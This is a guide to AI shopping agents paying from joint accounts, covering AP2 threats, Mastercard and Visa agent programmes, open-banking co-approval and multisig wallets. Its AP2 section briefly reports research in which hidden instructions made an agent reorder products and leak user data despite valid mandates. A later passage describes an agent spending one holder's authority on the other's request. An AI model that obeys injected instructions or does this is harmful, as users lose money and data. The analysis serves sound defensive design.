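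Aviv and colleagues examined version 0.2 more broadly. They listed 48 threats, scored each one for five AP2 system designs, and rated eight high in at least one design. Because no complete public deployment was available, they built a test system and used it to demonstrate all eight threats and the defences against them.

Each score averages a standard measure of severity with a measure of the risk that AI agents add, both out of 10. The result is then multiplied by 0.97, because the attacks are demonstrations rather than known crimes. For misleading information that reaches an agent before anyone signs, the calculation is:

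(8.3 + 6.5) ÷ 2 × 0.97 ≈ 7.2

A threat counts as high if it scores at least 7.0, so this one only just qualifies. Mandate reuse scored 6.3 with one shopping agent and 6.7 with several working at once. The agent-risk figure is the sum of ten factors, each of which the researchers scored as absent, partial or full, so small differences between threats' scores shouldn't be given much weight.

Aviv and colleagues' main finding doesn't depend on the exact scores. A valid signature shows that someone approved the mandate, but the purchase may still not be what the user wanted if the agent drafted the mandate from bad information. They also cite earlier work by Debi and colleagues, in which hidden instructions made an AP2-style shopping agent change how it ranked products and leak user data, even though the mandates were properly signed.

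*A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) models the specifications of four protocols (AP2, x402, MPP and ACP) and checks whether security properties hold throughout a payment. This can reveal gaps in a written standard, but not whether a particular wallet follows it.

If the agent buys the wrong thing, the constraints cap the loss, at $6,000 under Ben's mandate. But Luitel (2026) points out in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* that they don't determine who bears it. Aviv and colleagues' list of possible attackers includes a dishonest user but not a second account holder. On a joint account, a mistake under Ben's mandate could cost Ana money even though she never signed anything.

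## Registering a shared card with Mastercard and Visa agent programmes

Someone has to enrol a card before the household agent can use it to pay a shop. Mastercard and Visa each run a programme for this. Their documents call the person who enrols a card "the consumer", "the user" or "the cardholder", always in the singular. When two people share the money behind a card, who that person is depends on the type of card.

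### Three kinds of shared card

Ana and Ben probably each have a debit card for their joint account. The two cards usually have different numbers but draw on the same $9,600. Ben can already pay with his card without asking Ana, so he can presumably enrol it with an agent without asking her either. Ana's consent enrols hers. (A both-to-sign account is a poor fit for a debit card, since the card lets one person pay alone.)

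With a joint credit card, Ana and Ben share a debt instead of a balance, and each generally owes the bank whatever the other spends. Either of them could probably enrol the card alone. If Ben did so and his agent then bought $2,000 of camping equipment, the bank could ask Ana for the money.

Consent is more complicated for an authorised user's card. If Ana's sister has a card on Ana's credit account, Ana alone owes the bill. The sister may be able to enrol the card herself, since she holds it and knows its details. But she would be letting software spend on Ana's credit, when Ana agreed only to let her sister spend. The agent's developer should get Ana's consent as well.

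These answers are inferences from who may use each card and who pays for it. In practice, whose consent is needed often depends on the card issuer's identity check. *Agentic Credentials for Purchases*, a guide from Basis Theory, which stores card data for developers, lists an enrolment step in which "the consumer confirms ownership of the card". An authorised user could pass or fail this step depending on how the issuer runs it. If the issuer texts a code to Ana's phone, her sister can't finish without her, but if it texts the sister, Ana may not find out until the bill arrives. The same applies to a joint credit card, especially if the issuer has printed one number on both holders' cards.

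### How Agent Pay registers agents

In April 2025, Mastercard announced Agent Pay, which required AI agents to register and pass verification before they could pay for anyone (Mastercard, 2025). Mastercard still states on its product page that "Only registered agents can transact". A registered agent pays with an agentic token, Mastercard's name for a card token made for an agent. The token lets the issuer and the merchant recognise that an agent is making the purchase, and it can include limits on individual transactions.

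Registration covers the agent and the company behind it. Mastercard would presumably register a popular shopping assistant once, not once for every household that uses it. So a shop can use registration to check that the assistant is genuine, but not that Ana or Ben has allowed it to use a card.

Shops need a way to tell registered agents from other bots. *Scaling agentic commerce with trust* (Fourez, 2025), by Mastercard's chief digital officer, describes the company's solution, the Agent Pay Acceptance Framework. The agent signs its requests to the shop's website using Web Bot Auth, an emerging standard for proving a bot's identity. The content delivery network, the servers that pass traffic to and from the website, checks the signature. The agent then fills in the ordinary checkout form with a version of its token that fits the usual card fields. The shop doesn't have to write any new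 code.

A shop that connects more closely to the agent can also receive "purchase intent data", which includes the contents of the basket, the spending limit and the period in which the agent may buy. It can receive data about the consumer too, so that it recognises a returning customer. If Ben sent the agent, the shop could learn a lot about Ben and what he wants, but none of the data Fourez lists concerns a second holder.

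Mastercard has enabled all its European issuers for Agent Pay "at a network level", according to its *Europe is Building the Foundations for Trusted Agentic Commerce*. That probably means the network can carry the payments, but an individual bank may still not offer the service to its customers.

### Verifiable Intent's three layers

An agentic token doesn't prove that Ben asked for a particular purchase, so Mastercard and Google developed Verifiable Intent to provide that proof. Fourez (2026) announced it in March in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* and promised to build it into Agent Pay within months. By September, Pulse 2.0's *Mastercard Launches Agent Connect And Expands Agent Suite For Merchants* described Agent Pay as using it.

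Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), a draft specification at version 0.1, defines up to three layers of signed records. Each layer contains the public key that must verify the next layer's signature, unless the user has left the agent no decisions to make.

| Layer | Who signs it | What it contains | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The credential provider | Identity details such as the user's email address, the card's last four digits, the card scheme, and the public key of the user's device | About a year |
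| 2, immediate mode | The user's device | The final basket and payment details | About 15 minutes |
| 2, autonomous mode | The user's device | Constraints on the basket and the payment, and the agent's public key | 24 hours to 30 days |
| 3, autonomous mode only | The agent | The final payment details for the card network, and the final basket for the merchant | About 5 minutes |

Immediate mode works much like AP2's human-present flow. Ben approves the finished basket, and the agent only passes his approval on. Layer 2 doesn't include the agent's key, so the agent can't sign anything for him.

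Autonomous mode resembles AP2's human-not-present flow. Suppose Ben gives the agent two weeks to buy a green tent for less than $300 from a named shop. His phone signs these constraints in Layer 2. According to the FIDO Alliance, he has to pass a biometric check, such as a fingerprint scan, before the agent can complete a purchase.

On the ninth day, the agent finds a tent for $260. It signs a record of the payment details for the card network and a record of the basket for the shop. The transaction ID in the network's record must equal the hash of the checkout in the shop's record. This stops the agent from showing the shop one basket while the network approves a payment for another.

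A company checking the purchase can then trace it back to Ben. The agent's signature must match the key in Layer 2, Ben's signature on Layer 2 must match the device key in Layer 1, and the credential provider must have signed Layer 1. As in AP2, the card network doesn't have to see what he bought.

Ben could still end up with a red tent after asking for a green one. Software checks the amount, payee and merchant, but the specification treats the product name, brand, colour and size as context, so a red tent for $260 from the right shop could pass every automatic check. The signed record would then help Ben prove what he had asked for.

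Mastercard puts six subjects outside the specification:

- how messages travel between the companies
- how companies create and manage keys
- how credential providers enrol people
- the programming interfaces of agent platforms
- how to resolve disputes
- how the format relates to regulations on payments and card data

The specification excludes enrolment, and this matters most for a shared card. A shop couldn't tell whether a credential provider had checked Ana's sister carefully or hardly at all before issuing her Layer 1. Fourez writes that the signed records give everyone an audit trail in a dispute. They may well do so, but the specification doesn't decide who wins or who pays for the mistake.

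### When Ana and Ben each enrol a card

The layers tie one user's device key to one card. Mastercard describes the layers only for a single user, so any conclusion about two people with one account is an inference.

If Ana and Ben each enrol their own debit card, they get separate Layer 1 credentials. Each credential contains the cardholder's email address, the last four digits of their card and the key from their phone. Ana and Ben can then each sign a Layer 2 without the other.

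This gives them better evidence of who approved a purchase than a shared login would. If Ben's phone signed for the tent, Ana can show that hers didn't. That evidence won't determine their shares, though, because net contributions depend mostly on who benefited from a payment.

Nothing listed in Layer 1 identifies the account behind the card. A shop or card network that saw both credentials couldn't tell from them that the two people's cards draw on the same $9,600. The limits in Ben's Layer 2 also don't apply to Ana's purchases, so the two could overspend the account just as they could with two AP2 budgets. Their bank could spot this because it knows which account each card belongs to.

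A household agent that works for both cardholders could use one holder's authority to carry out the other's request. Suppose Ana lets it spend up to $200 at a supermarket, and Ben, who has signed nothing, asks it to buy $90 of wine there. If the agent bought the wine under Ana's authority, every signature would be genuine and the purchase would be within her limits, so the record would show Ana as the person who authorised it. The developer has to prevent this by making the agent use only the credentials of the holder who is asking.

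Shared devices weaken the evidence too. If Ana and Ben have both registered their fingerprints on the family tablet, either of them can probably unlock a key stored there. The signature would show only that someone with access to the tablet approved the purchase. A couple would have more reliable records if each partner enrolled on their own phone, though this may be less convenient.

The lifetimes could cause trouble when a couple separates. If Ben signs a 30-day Layer 2 the day before Ana moves out, his agent can keep spending for another 29 days, or until the bank declines a payment. Ana can't cancel it with her own key. Ben's Layer 1 lasts about a year, so he can also sign a new Layer 2 whenever he likes. To stop him, she would have to go to the bank, or perhaps to the credential provider.

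For an authorised user, the credential could name the wrong person. If Ana's sister enrols her card, Layer 1 would presumably contain the sister's email address and device key, and the last four digits of a card that Ana pays for. None of the contents that Mastercard lists would identify Ana, so a shop could verify the whole chain without learning that the person who owes the money had no part in it.

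### Enrolling a card with Visa

Visa Intelligent Commerce combines card tokens, passkeys and approved instructions. A passkey is a cryptographic key that a person unlocks with a fingerprint, face scan or device PIN. Visa accepts credit, debit and prepaid cards that are eligible for its tokens. Its developer guide describes a one-time enrolment for each card, which would go as follows for Ben's debit card.

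1. Ben enters his card details in the agent's app.
2. The company behind the agent asks Visa for an agentic token. It keeps the token and doesn't store the card number for later use.
3. The card issuer checks Ben's identity if it requires this. It might text or email him a code, send him to its banking app, or phone him.
4. Ben sets up a passkey on his phone, which Visa links to the token.
5. The agent's app confirms that the card is ready to use.

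If the passkey setup fails, the agent can't create a purchase instruction for Ben unless Visa has specifically approved it to work without a passkey. Visa tells developers not to retry silently. They have to tell Ben that the setup failed and take him back through the identity check.

The company behind the agent must also register with the Visa Agent Registry Service so that Visa can verify the agent's signature when the agent requests payment credentials. When a firm signs up to request these tokens, a required setting marks it as an AI agent. Smaller developers can connect through an "Agent Enabler", a firm that holds the Visa identifier for several agents.

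The issuer's identity check offers some protection on a shared card, but how much depends on the issuer's response. Suppose Ana has enrolled her card with the household agent from her phone, and Ben then opens the same agent account on his. The agent asks Visa whether Ben's phone has a passkey for Ana's token. It doesn't, so the agent asks to link the phone. The answer can be approval, a demand for further checks, or a refusal. If the issuer requires a code and sends it to Ana, she finds out and can stop Ben, but she may hear nothing if it approves the phone straight away.

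If Ana has already set up a passkey on the family tablet, Visa's guide lets the agent skip both the device link and the issuer's check. Ben might then need only to unlock the passkey, which he could do if the tablet recognises his fingerprint. The guide doesn't discuss two people sharing a device, so this too is inference.

### Instructions and payment credentials

After enrolment, the agent needs Ben to approve a purchase instruction. Visa lists the fields that a developer sends, including a description, a decline threshold with its currency, and the instruction's expiry time. The decline threshold is presumably the amount above which Visa refuses the payment. The request also includes a customer ID, device details, and the result and time of the authentication.

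According to PYMNTS's *Visa Gives AI Shopping Agents ‘Intelligent Commerce’ Superpowers*, which covered the 2025 launch, these instructions let the user set dollar limits, restrict merchant types or require an approval prompt at the time of purchase. For Ben's purchases, the prompt would presumably go to Ben, so it would protect Ana no better than the confirmation step in ChatGPT Wallet.

Once Ben has approved an instruction, the agent can ask Visa for payment credentials. The token and the passkey together give an issuer good evidence that a registered agent is paying with an enrolled card, and that someone unlocked the passkey on the linked device. Visa claims that each transaction in a European test programme called Agentic Ready is "directly linked to a verified user and their explicit instruction". For Ben's purchase, the verified user would be Ben, so the link is not evidence that Ana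 agreed or that the purchase stays within Ben's share of the money.

### What the Trusted Agent Protocol tells a shop

The Trusted Agent Protocol lets a shop verify an agent that visits its website. According to Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*, an agent approved by Visa includes a signature in each request. The shop uses certain parts of the request to rebuild the text that the agent should have signed, then checks the signature against that text using the agent's public key. If the signature is valid, the shop knows that the request came from that agent and that nobody changed it on the way.

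The protocol uses the same internet standard for signed messages as Web Bot Auth, the system that Mastercard uses. A shop might therefore be able to recognise both networks' agents with much the same software.

Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, an agent can send a shop three kinds of information. Visa said at the launch that one is the agent's intent, meaning whether it is there to look up a product or to buy it. TechIntelPro's *Visa Launches Trusted Agent Protocol for Secure AI Commerce* lists the other two as data that help the shop recognise an existing customer and optional payment information.

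In VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*, a Visa executive said that agents would provide "who the underlying consumer is". This is useful for loyalty points and delivery addresses, but it does not show that the consumer approved the purchase. If Ana and Ben share a supermarket account, the shop could recognise the household without knowing which of them sent the agent.

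The protocol's signature proves that the agent is genuine, but a genuine agent can still present Ana's card at checkout for Ben's order. A shop that also wants evidence of approval therefore has to rely on the payment side, where Intelligent Commerce checks the passkey and the instruction.

### What the networks' rules cover

Visa's main rulebook, the Visa Core Rules, has contained express provisions on agentic transactions since April 2026, according to *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, an analysis by the US law firm FBT Gibbons. The provisions require identity verification that follows the Intelligent Commerce specifications. *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) dates the release of Visa's new framework to 18 April.

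If the rulebook requires companies to verify identity as the specifications set out, a specification written for one consumer could in effect become a rule. How that rule applies to a joint holder of a shared card would depend on how Visa and the issuer interpret it.

Purchases that an agent makes long after the instruction fit poorly into the card networks' older categories. FBT Gibbons explains that the networks distinguish payments started by the customer from those started by the merchant under an earlier arrangement. Suppose Ben asks for a tent in June and the agent picks a shop in July. Ben may never have dealt with that shop, so there is no earlier payment for the merchant to refer to. If the network treats Ben as having started the payment, it expects him to authenticate it then, when he may be asleep. Ana might be awake and willing to approve it, but the passkey for Ben's card is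 on his phone.

Neither network's developer documents explain what to do about a joint holder or an authorised user. These include Visa's Intelligent Commerce guide (as of 16 November 2026), its Trusted Agent Protocol overview (as of 29 November 2026), the README for Verifiable Intent version 0.1 (last updated in April 2026) and Mastercard's Agent Pay page (as of August 2026).

Such a rule may still exist elsewhere. The rulebook that Mastercard (2026) issued on 2 June governs the banks and other companies on its network. The headings of its first four chapters don't mention joint holders or authorised users. However, one heading is "Responsibility for Transactions", and the rules under it could easily affect both groups. The Visa Core Rules could contain something similar. An issuer's cardholder agreement may also restrict who can enrol a card, or make the main account holder responsible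 for an authorised user's agent.

Anyone who connects an agent to a shared card should therefore ask the issuer whether each person's card has its own number, whose phone receives the enrolment code, and whether the other holder gets a notice. The answers will probably affect Ana more than the choice between Mastercard and Visa.

### What each programme checks

The entries below list the checks in the networks' published descriptions of each programme. "None described" means those descriptions mention no such check, though a rulebook may include one or an issuer may add one.

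| | Agent Pay | Verifiable Intent | Visa Intelligent Commerce | Trusted Agent Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The agent** | Mastercard registers and verifies it | In autonomous mode, its signature must match the key the user approved | Visa registers it and verifies its signature | The shop verifies its signature |
| **The card** | The agent pays with an agentic token | Layer 1 names the card scheme and the last four digits | Visa issues an agentic token, and the issuer may check the user's identity | Optional payment information |
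| **The approving person** | The consumer gives consent with a biometric check | The user's device signs Layer 2 | The consumer unlocks a passkey tied to a device | Data that help the shop recognise the customer, which don't prove approval |
| **The limit** | Shops with a closer connection can see the transaction limit | Software checks the amount, the payee and the merchant | The instruction has a decline threshold and an end time | None described |
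| **The co-holder** | None described | None described | None described | None described |

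## Getting both holders' consent in open banking

The card networks describe no check for a co-holder's consent, but some bank-account systems include one. Australia has detailed rules on this, although they cover what an agent may see, not what it may pay. In the UK and India, a bank can hold a payment until everyone who needs to approve it has done so.

### Australia's options for sharing data

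Australia's Consumer Data Right is a legal scheme that lets customers share their banking and energy data with accredited firms. Suppose Ben wants the household agent to read the joint account's transactions, perhaps to work out each holder's share. According to the scheme's *Joint account implementation guide* (2025), by the country's competition regulator, the account has one of three settings.

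| Option | What the bank does when Ben asks to share data | Must the bank offer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-approval | Shares the data without asking Ana | Yes, and it is the default |
| Co-approval | Invites Ana to approve, and shares nothing from the joint account until she does | No |
| Non-disclosure | Shares nothing from the joint account | Yes |

The guide doesn't exempt both-to-sign accounts from the default, so Ben could apparently let the agent read every transaction on an account from which he couldn't withdraw money alone.

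Either holder can switch to a stricter option alone, but switching to a looser one requires every holder's agreement. The same compromise would suit Ana and Ben's spending limits. Requiring everyone's agreement can be awkward after a mistake. In one of the guide's examples, Perry accidentally turns off all sharing and can't turn it back on until his co-holder, Candice, agrees. Losing a data feed for a few days is a nuisance, but missing a rent payment would be much worse.

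Even under pre-approval, Ana can also withdraw her approval for a single firm that Ben authorised and leave other sharing in place.

Ana can use these powers only if she knows what Ben has done, so the bank must notify her when he gives, changes or withdraws an authorisation, and when one expires. She can choose to get these notices in weekly, fortnightly or monthly batches, or not at all. Under pre-approval, a notice may reach her after a firm has begun receiving data, so she can stop further sharing but can't get back what the firm already has. The bank must also give both holders an online dashboard showing which firm receives what data, and until when.

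The bank must warn Ben before he does something that may trigger a notice to Ana. The household agent should likewise warn him before it contacts her about a transfer.

The scheme also covers people who join an account later. If Ben added Ana to his account, pre-approval would apply by default, and the rules would treat her as having approved his existing authorisations, according to Consumer Data Right's *Removing a joint account holder*. Ana should therefore check the dashboard when she joins.

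The scheme excludes joint bank accounts unless every holder is at least 18 and has at least one account at that bank that they can use online. If Ana were Ben's elderly mother and had never registered for online banking, he couldn't connect an agent to their account through the scheme. He might be tempted to give the agent his password instead.

### The exception for a risk of harm

A bank isn't liable for breaking the joint-account rules if it considered doing so necessary to prevent physical, psychological or financial harm or abuse to any person. If Ben abuses Ana and she is preparing to leave, the bank can let her share the account's data as if the account were hers alone. It doesn't have to seek Ben's approval, send him a notice or show the sharing on his dashboard.

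If Ben asks, the bank can also refuse to share data. In that case, the guide recommends sending the outside firm a generic error code, such as one for an unavailable account, so that the refusal has no repercussions for Ana. An agent that receives a generic error should report that the connection failed, without speculating about the reason or asking Ana to fix the connection.

The exception depends on identifying who is at risk. A bank may have already identified them for other purposes, but an AI agent usually can't.

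### Australian payments and PayTo

None of these options gives Ana a say over payments. The Australian Treasury's *Consumer Data Right* consultation proposed "action initiation", which would let customers use the scheme to instruct a business to act for them, including by making a payment. Mallesons' *The government announces its plans for the CDR* reports that the legislation has passed, but the regulator's October 2025 guide still applies the three options only to sharing data. An agent's developer shouldn't assume that co-approval on an Australian account will stop a transfer.

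Australians can already authorise payments through a separate system, PayTo. A customer approves an agreement through their bank, and a business can then take payments from the account on the agreed terms. The owners of a joint account can authorise, decline, pause or cancel these agreements, according to Westpac's *I'm a signatory for a family member's bank account*. A person who is only a signatory can't, unless the owner has also given them third-party access online.

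Ben would therefore qualify on his account with Ana, but not on his mother's account if she had made him only a signatory. It is unclear from Westpac's rule whether both owners have to approve an agreement on a both-to-sign account. Presumably, on an either-to-sign account, Ben's approval is enough and Ana could pause or cancel the agreement afterwards. These are one bank's rules, so anyone using PayTo with a joint account should ask their bank about both points.

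### Following one payment through the UK system

The UK's Open Banking Standard supports payments that need several approvals. An early version allowed only one person to approve a payment through an outside firm. Open Banking's *Multi-authorisation for SME* (2018) proposed changing this, mainly for small businesses, so a couple should check that their bank supports multiple approvals on a personal account.

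Suppose Ana and Ben bank in the UK (amounts stay in dollars for comparison). The agent reaches the account through a payment firm, which first registers Ben's $6,000 transfer with the bank. The bank creates a consent record with the status AWAU ("Awaiting Authorisation"). The agent can prepare the payment, but Ben must then log in to his bank, see the details and approve them himself.

The next step depends on the account mandate. The table combines the message flow in Open Banking's *Payment Initiation API Profile* with the status codes in Open Banking's *Payment Status* (2026). A bank may use more codes or skip some.

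| Event | One approval | Two approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Ben approves | Consent: AUTH (authorised) | Consent: AUTH |
| The payment firm submits the payment | Consent: COND (used). Payment: RCVD (received) | Consent: COND. Payment: PDNG (pending) or PATC (awaiting more approvals) |
| Ana approves | Not needed | Multiple authorisation: AUTH |
| The bank completes its checks | Payment: ACSP (settlement in process) | Payment: ACSP |
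| The bank takes $6,000 from the joint account, leaving $3,600 | Payment: ACSC | Payment: ACSC |
| Ben's own account receives the money | Payment: ACCC | Payment: ACCC |

When only one holder has to approve, the whole sequence can take seconds, and no one has to contact Ana. Requiring both holders' approval would keep the $9,600 in the account until she approves.

The code AUTH on the consent record means only that Ben has approved. The agent has to check a different record, called MultiAuthorisation, to learn whether Ana has approved too. An agent that checks only the consent record could tell Ben that everyone had agreed when Ana hadn't seen the request.

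MultiAuthorisation must include a status, but the bank may leave out the number of approvals required, the number received and the deadline. The standard's diagrams use both AWAU and AWAF to mean waiting for a second approver, while the payment's own status can be PDNG or PATC. Software should recognise all four codes as meaning that the payment is still waiting.

The published message flow ends with a successful second approval. If Ana refuses, the payment presumably becomes RJCT ("Rejected"). A bank can also reject it after she approves. For example, if the agent bought Ana's $5,000 furniture while Ben's transfer was waiting, only $4,600 would remain, and the transfer could fail for lack of funds. The payment firm can ask the bank beforehand whether there is enough money, but the answer may be out of date by the time Ana approves.

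Ana and Ben can't use this system to add a second approval to an either-to-sign account. The firm may request "Single" or "Any" authorisation when it registers a payment. "Single" limits the payment to accounts that need one approval, and "Any" accepts whatever the account requires. Neither option makes the bank ask for Ana's approval when the account mandate doesn't require it. She and Ben would have to change the mandate, or rely on the agent to ask her before it registers the payment.

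### India's joint accounts and software delegates

India launched a similar feature in October 2025 on the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), the country's main system for instant bank payments. UPI's steering committee had endorsed it that June, according to the *Abridged Minutes of UPI Steering Committee Meeting held on 27th June 2025* (2025) from NPCI, the company that runs UPI. One person starts a payment, and the bank makes it only after all the required signatories have approved, according to Outlook Business' *Small Payments Through Smart Glasses, UPI-Based Cash Withdrawals*. FinTech BizNews' *New Digital Payment Innovations Launched* adds that joint account holders can use the feature and that each signatory can approve from any UPI or bank app. So Ana wouldn't need the app Ben used, and the system would keep a digital record of her approval.

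India also has explicit rules for letting software pay. Under the UPI Circle scheme, an account holder (the "primary user") can let a "secondary user" pay from the account. An NPCI circular of 8 October 2025 allows the secondary user to be a device or software (Khaitan & Co, *Enabling Agentic Payments on UPI Rails*, 2025). The software must stay within rules that the primary user sets.

In UPI Circle's partial delegation, the secondary user requests a payment and the primary user completes it with a PIN. In full delegation, the secondary user can pay without the primary user's PIN. *What's New in UPI* (Khurana and Singhal, 2025) places software under full delegation. At launch, UPI Circle limited each delegation to 5,000 rupees per payment and 15,000 rupees a month (NPCI, *RBI Governor Launches Key Digital Payment Initiatives at Global Fintech Festival 2024*, 2024). If those limits apply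 to the household agent, it could send less than $200 a month, far below Ben's $6,000.

Another launch rule let a secondary user accept delegation from only one primary user. If that also applies to software, a household agent could act for Ana or Ben but not both, so the bank would at least know whose delegate it was. None of these descriptions of the two features covers whether an agent with full delegation from Ben could pay from an account that also needs Ana's approval. Until NPCI or the bank confirms otherwise, a developer should assume that Ana still has to approve.

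### Whether a second approval is worth the delay

If only Ben has to approve the payment, he gets his $6,000 almost immediately, and Ana may have to sue for up to $4,200. If both must approve, Ana can prevent the loss simply by not approving, which is a large advantage because a customer can't revoke a UK payment after authorising it. She also has a chance to notice that the agent has the wrong payee or that a fraudster has misled Ben. The second approval protects them only if Ana reads the request and approves it herself, not if the agent has her login.

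The delay can also cost Ben money, for example if his tax is due while Ana is on a long flight. On a both-to-sign account, she can even stop him from moving money that is clearly his, which is $1,800 of the balance with the rent split equally. She doesn't have to give a reason, and after a bad separation she may refuse everything.

The veto is most dangerous when the person who needs the money is leaving an abuser. The Australian harm exception has no easy equivalent for payments. A bank that shares data without Ben's approval takes none of his money, but if it paid Ana $3,000 from a both-to-sign account without his approval, he might have a claim for breach of the account mandate, as the innocent holder did in *Catlin*.

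Requiring two approvals for every payment would therefore be bad for most households. Ana and Ben could instead keep next month's $2,400 rent and some grocery money in an either-to-sign account that the agent can use, and the rest in a both-to-sign savings account. The rent would never have to wait for an approval, but Ben would need Ana's agreement to move most of the money. Each should also have some money in their own name, so that neither depends on the other's approval in an emergency.

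### What the agent should do while a payment is pending

An agent should first tell Ben that the payment is waiting for Ana's approval and that no money has moved. If both holders have agreed to let it contact her, it can send her the amount, the payee and Ben's stated reason, and perhaps one reminder. She should approve in her own banking app, where she can see the details that the bank will act on. The agent should not treat her silence, or a message from Ben saying she agreed, as consent.

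The agent needs a deadline because a payment can wait indefinitely. The bank sets no time limit unless the payment firm requests a completion time when it registers the payment. *Why is my payment stuck in Processing for Business Accounts*, a support page from the payments firm Token.io, describes this wait as a normal interim state for business accounts at Allied Irish Banks, with no predefined timeout. A payment that has waited three days hasn't necessarily failed, so the agent shouldn't send a second one.

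If the connection drops, the agent can safely repeat the same request through the payment firm. Each request carries an idempotency key, a unique label that lets the bank recognise a repeat and return the original payment's ID instead of creating a new payment. A retry with a new consent and key could produce two transfers, and Ana might approve both by mistake.

The agent should also reserve the $6,000 in its ledger until the bank rejects the payment or takes the money. With $2,400 already reserved for rent, that leaves $1,200 for other spending. Some banks notify the payment firm when the last approval arrives, but the agent should still check the status from time to time.

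ACSC means the money has left the joint account but may not have reached Ben. ACCC means his account has received it. ACWP means the receiving bank has accepted the money but hasn't credited it yet. BLCK means the receiving bank has blocked the money and won't return it to the sending bank. The agent should tell Ben the actual status each time rather than describe all four as "sent".

If Ben changes his mind before Ana approves, he can't revoke his own consent. The agent should tell him to contact the bank and, if he is willing, to ask Ana to decline. If she declines, the agent shouldn't try again with a card or a different account, or split the payment into twelve payments of $500. It should tell Ben that the payment didn't go through and leave them to discuss it.

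## Choosing how many keys must approve a payment from a shared wallet

When people hold cryptocurrency keys themselves, there is no bank to hold a payment until the other person approves. Instead, the number of keys the wallet requires serves as the account mandate. Suppose Ana and Ben keep their $9,600 in a shared wallet, in a cryptocurrency that tracks the dollar, and Ben again asks the household agent to send him $6,000.

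### Keys and signatures

A private key is a very large secret number. Software uses it to calculate a public key, which anyone may see. Nobody knows a practical way to calculate the private key from the public one.

To approve a payment, Ben's software combines his private key with the payment's details to produce a digital signature, which the network checks against his public key.

A shared wallet can require several approvals either by giving each person or agent a complete key and counting the signatures, or by splitting one key into pieces that together produce a single signature. Either way, "2-of-3" means that any two of the three people or agents must take part.

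### Counting signatures with Safe

Safe is a multi-signature wallet on the Ethereum blockchain. It is a smart contract, a program that the blockchain runs, and it has no private key of its own. The contract stores a list of "owners" and a threshold, the minimum number of them who must approve a payment. When someone submits Ben's $6,000 payment with the signatures attached, the contract does the following:

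1. It calculates a hash of the payment.
2. It checks that each signer is on the current list.
3. It checks each signature.
4. It compares the number of valid approvals with the threshold.
5. It pays if there are enough, and otherwise cancels the transaction.

The owners can change the list or the threshold with the same number of approvals as a payment. In a 1-of-2 Safe, Ben could therefore remove Ana on his own, and she couldn't add herself back. (Owners can also enable modules, add-on contracts that pay without their signatures.)

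Whoever submits a payment doesn't have to be one of the signers, so an agent can prepare the payment, collect the signatures and submit them together without holding a key.

### Splitting one key with FROST

A threshold signature needs only one public key, and nobody has to hold the whole private key. Connolly, Komlo and colleagues (2024) specify one such scheme, FROST, in *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*. Cryptographers call the pieces of the private key "shares", but these are unrelated to anyone's share of the money.

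The pieces come from a secret polynomial. For a 2-of-3 wallet, this is a straight line, since two points determine a line and one point doesn't. Suppose the private key is 7 and the line is:

f(x) = 7 + 5x

The key is f(0). Ana gets f(1) = 12, Ben gets f(2) = 17 and the agent gets f(3) = 22. Any two of them could work out the key by combining their values.

| Pieces | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Ana's and Ben's | 2 × 12 − 1 × 17 = 7 |
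| Ana's and the agent's | (3 × 12 − 1 × 22) ÷ 2 = 7 |
| Ben's and the agent's | 3 × 17 − 2 × 22 = 7 |

The multipliers depend only on who is signing. When Ana signs with Ben, her multiplier is 2 ÷ (2 − 1) = 2 and his is 1 ÷ (1 − 2) = −1. A wallet that needed three signers would use a curve with an x² term, because three points determine such a curve.

With ordinary whole numbers, a single piece might reveal something about the key. If Ana knew the line sloped upwards, she would know the key was less than 12. FROST avoids this by doing the arithmetic modulo a huge prime number, so results wrap around like hours on a clock and a single piece is consistent with every possible key.

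If Ana and Ben did the calculation in the table, the complete key would exist on somebody's device, and a thief could steal it there. FROST produces the signature without ever reassembling the key. An ordinary signature of this type, a Schnorr signature, includes the number

z = r + c × s

where s is the private key, r is a random number that the signer uses once, and c is a number that depends on the payment. Because this is only addition and multiplication, Ana and Ben can each calculate a part of z. Suppose c is 3, Ana's random number is 4 and Ben's is 6:

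- Ana's part: 4 + 3 × 2 × 12 = 76
- Ben's part: 6 + 3 × (−1) × 17 = −45
- Total: 76 − 45 = 31

A single signer with the key 7 and the random number 10 would get the same result, 10 + 3 × 7 = 31. But neither Ana nor Ben has calculated the key, and their random numbers hide their pieces of it from each other.

The real protocol uses two random numbers for each signer. It ties the second to the payment and to what all the signers sent in an earlier round, which blocks a forgery attack on older schemes. Signers must never reuse these numbers, because doing so could let someone recover secret key material.

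A shared wallet's security can be undermined during set-up. A "trusted dealer" can create the key and hand out the pieces, but the dealer then knows the whole key. If Ben did this on his laptop and kept a copy, he could pay alone, however many approvals the wallet is meant to require. Ana should insist on distributed key generation, in which the devices create the pieces together and none of them learns the whole key.

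FROST also has a coordinator, which sends the payment to the signers for approval and combines their partial signatures. The coordinator needs no secret information, so the household agent could do this job without holding a share of the key.

### What other people can see

A Safe leaves far more evidence on the blockchain than a FROST wallet.

| | Safe | FROST |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals needed | Anyone can look up the threshold | The blockchain doesn't show that several people were involved |
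| Who approved a payment | The signatures identify the owners' addresses | One ordinary signature, whoever took part |
| Changes to the signers | The contract publishes each change | The key's pieces leave no public record |

If Ben and the agent sent the $6,000 from a Safe, Ana could show that their two keys had signed and hers hadn't. With FROST, she would need the coordinator's records to show this, and Ben might control those. This is a strong reason to prefer Safe for a couple who may later disagree about who approved a payment.

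This reduces privacy, because anyone who links Ana's address to her can see that she shares a wallet and which payments she approved. FROST hides both facts from outsiders, although amounts and recipients stay visible on most blockchains.

Replacing a signer is also simpler with Safe, because the remaining owners can swap a lost key for a new one if they still meet the threshold. The specification by Connolly and colleagues largely leaves out how keys are created and distributed. If Ana lost her piece of the key, the simplest safe option would probably be to create a new key and move the money.

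### Four set-ups for Ana, Ben and the agent

| Set-up | Ben wants $6,000 and Ana refuses | Ana loses her key |
|---|---|---|
| 1-of-2: Ana and Ben | Ben sends it alone | Ben can still pay |
| 2-of-2: Ana and Ben | The money stays | Nobody can pay |
| 2-of-3: Ana, Ben and the agent | The agent decides | Ben and the agent can still pay |
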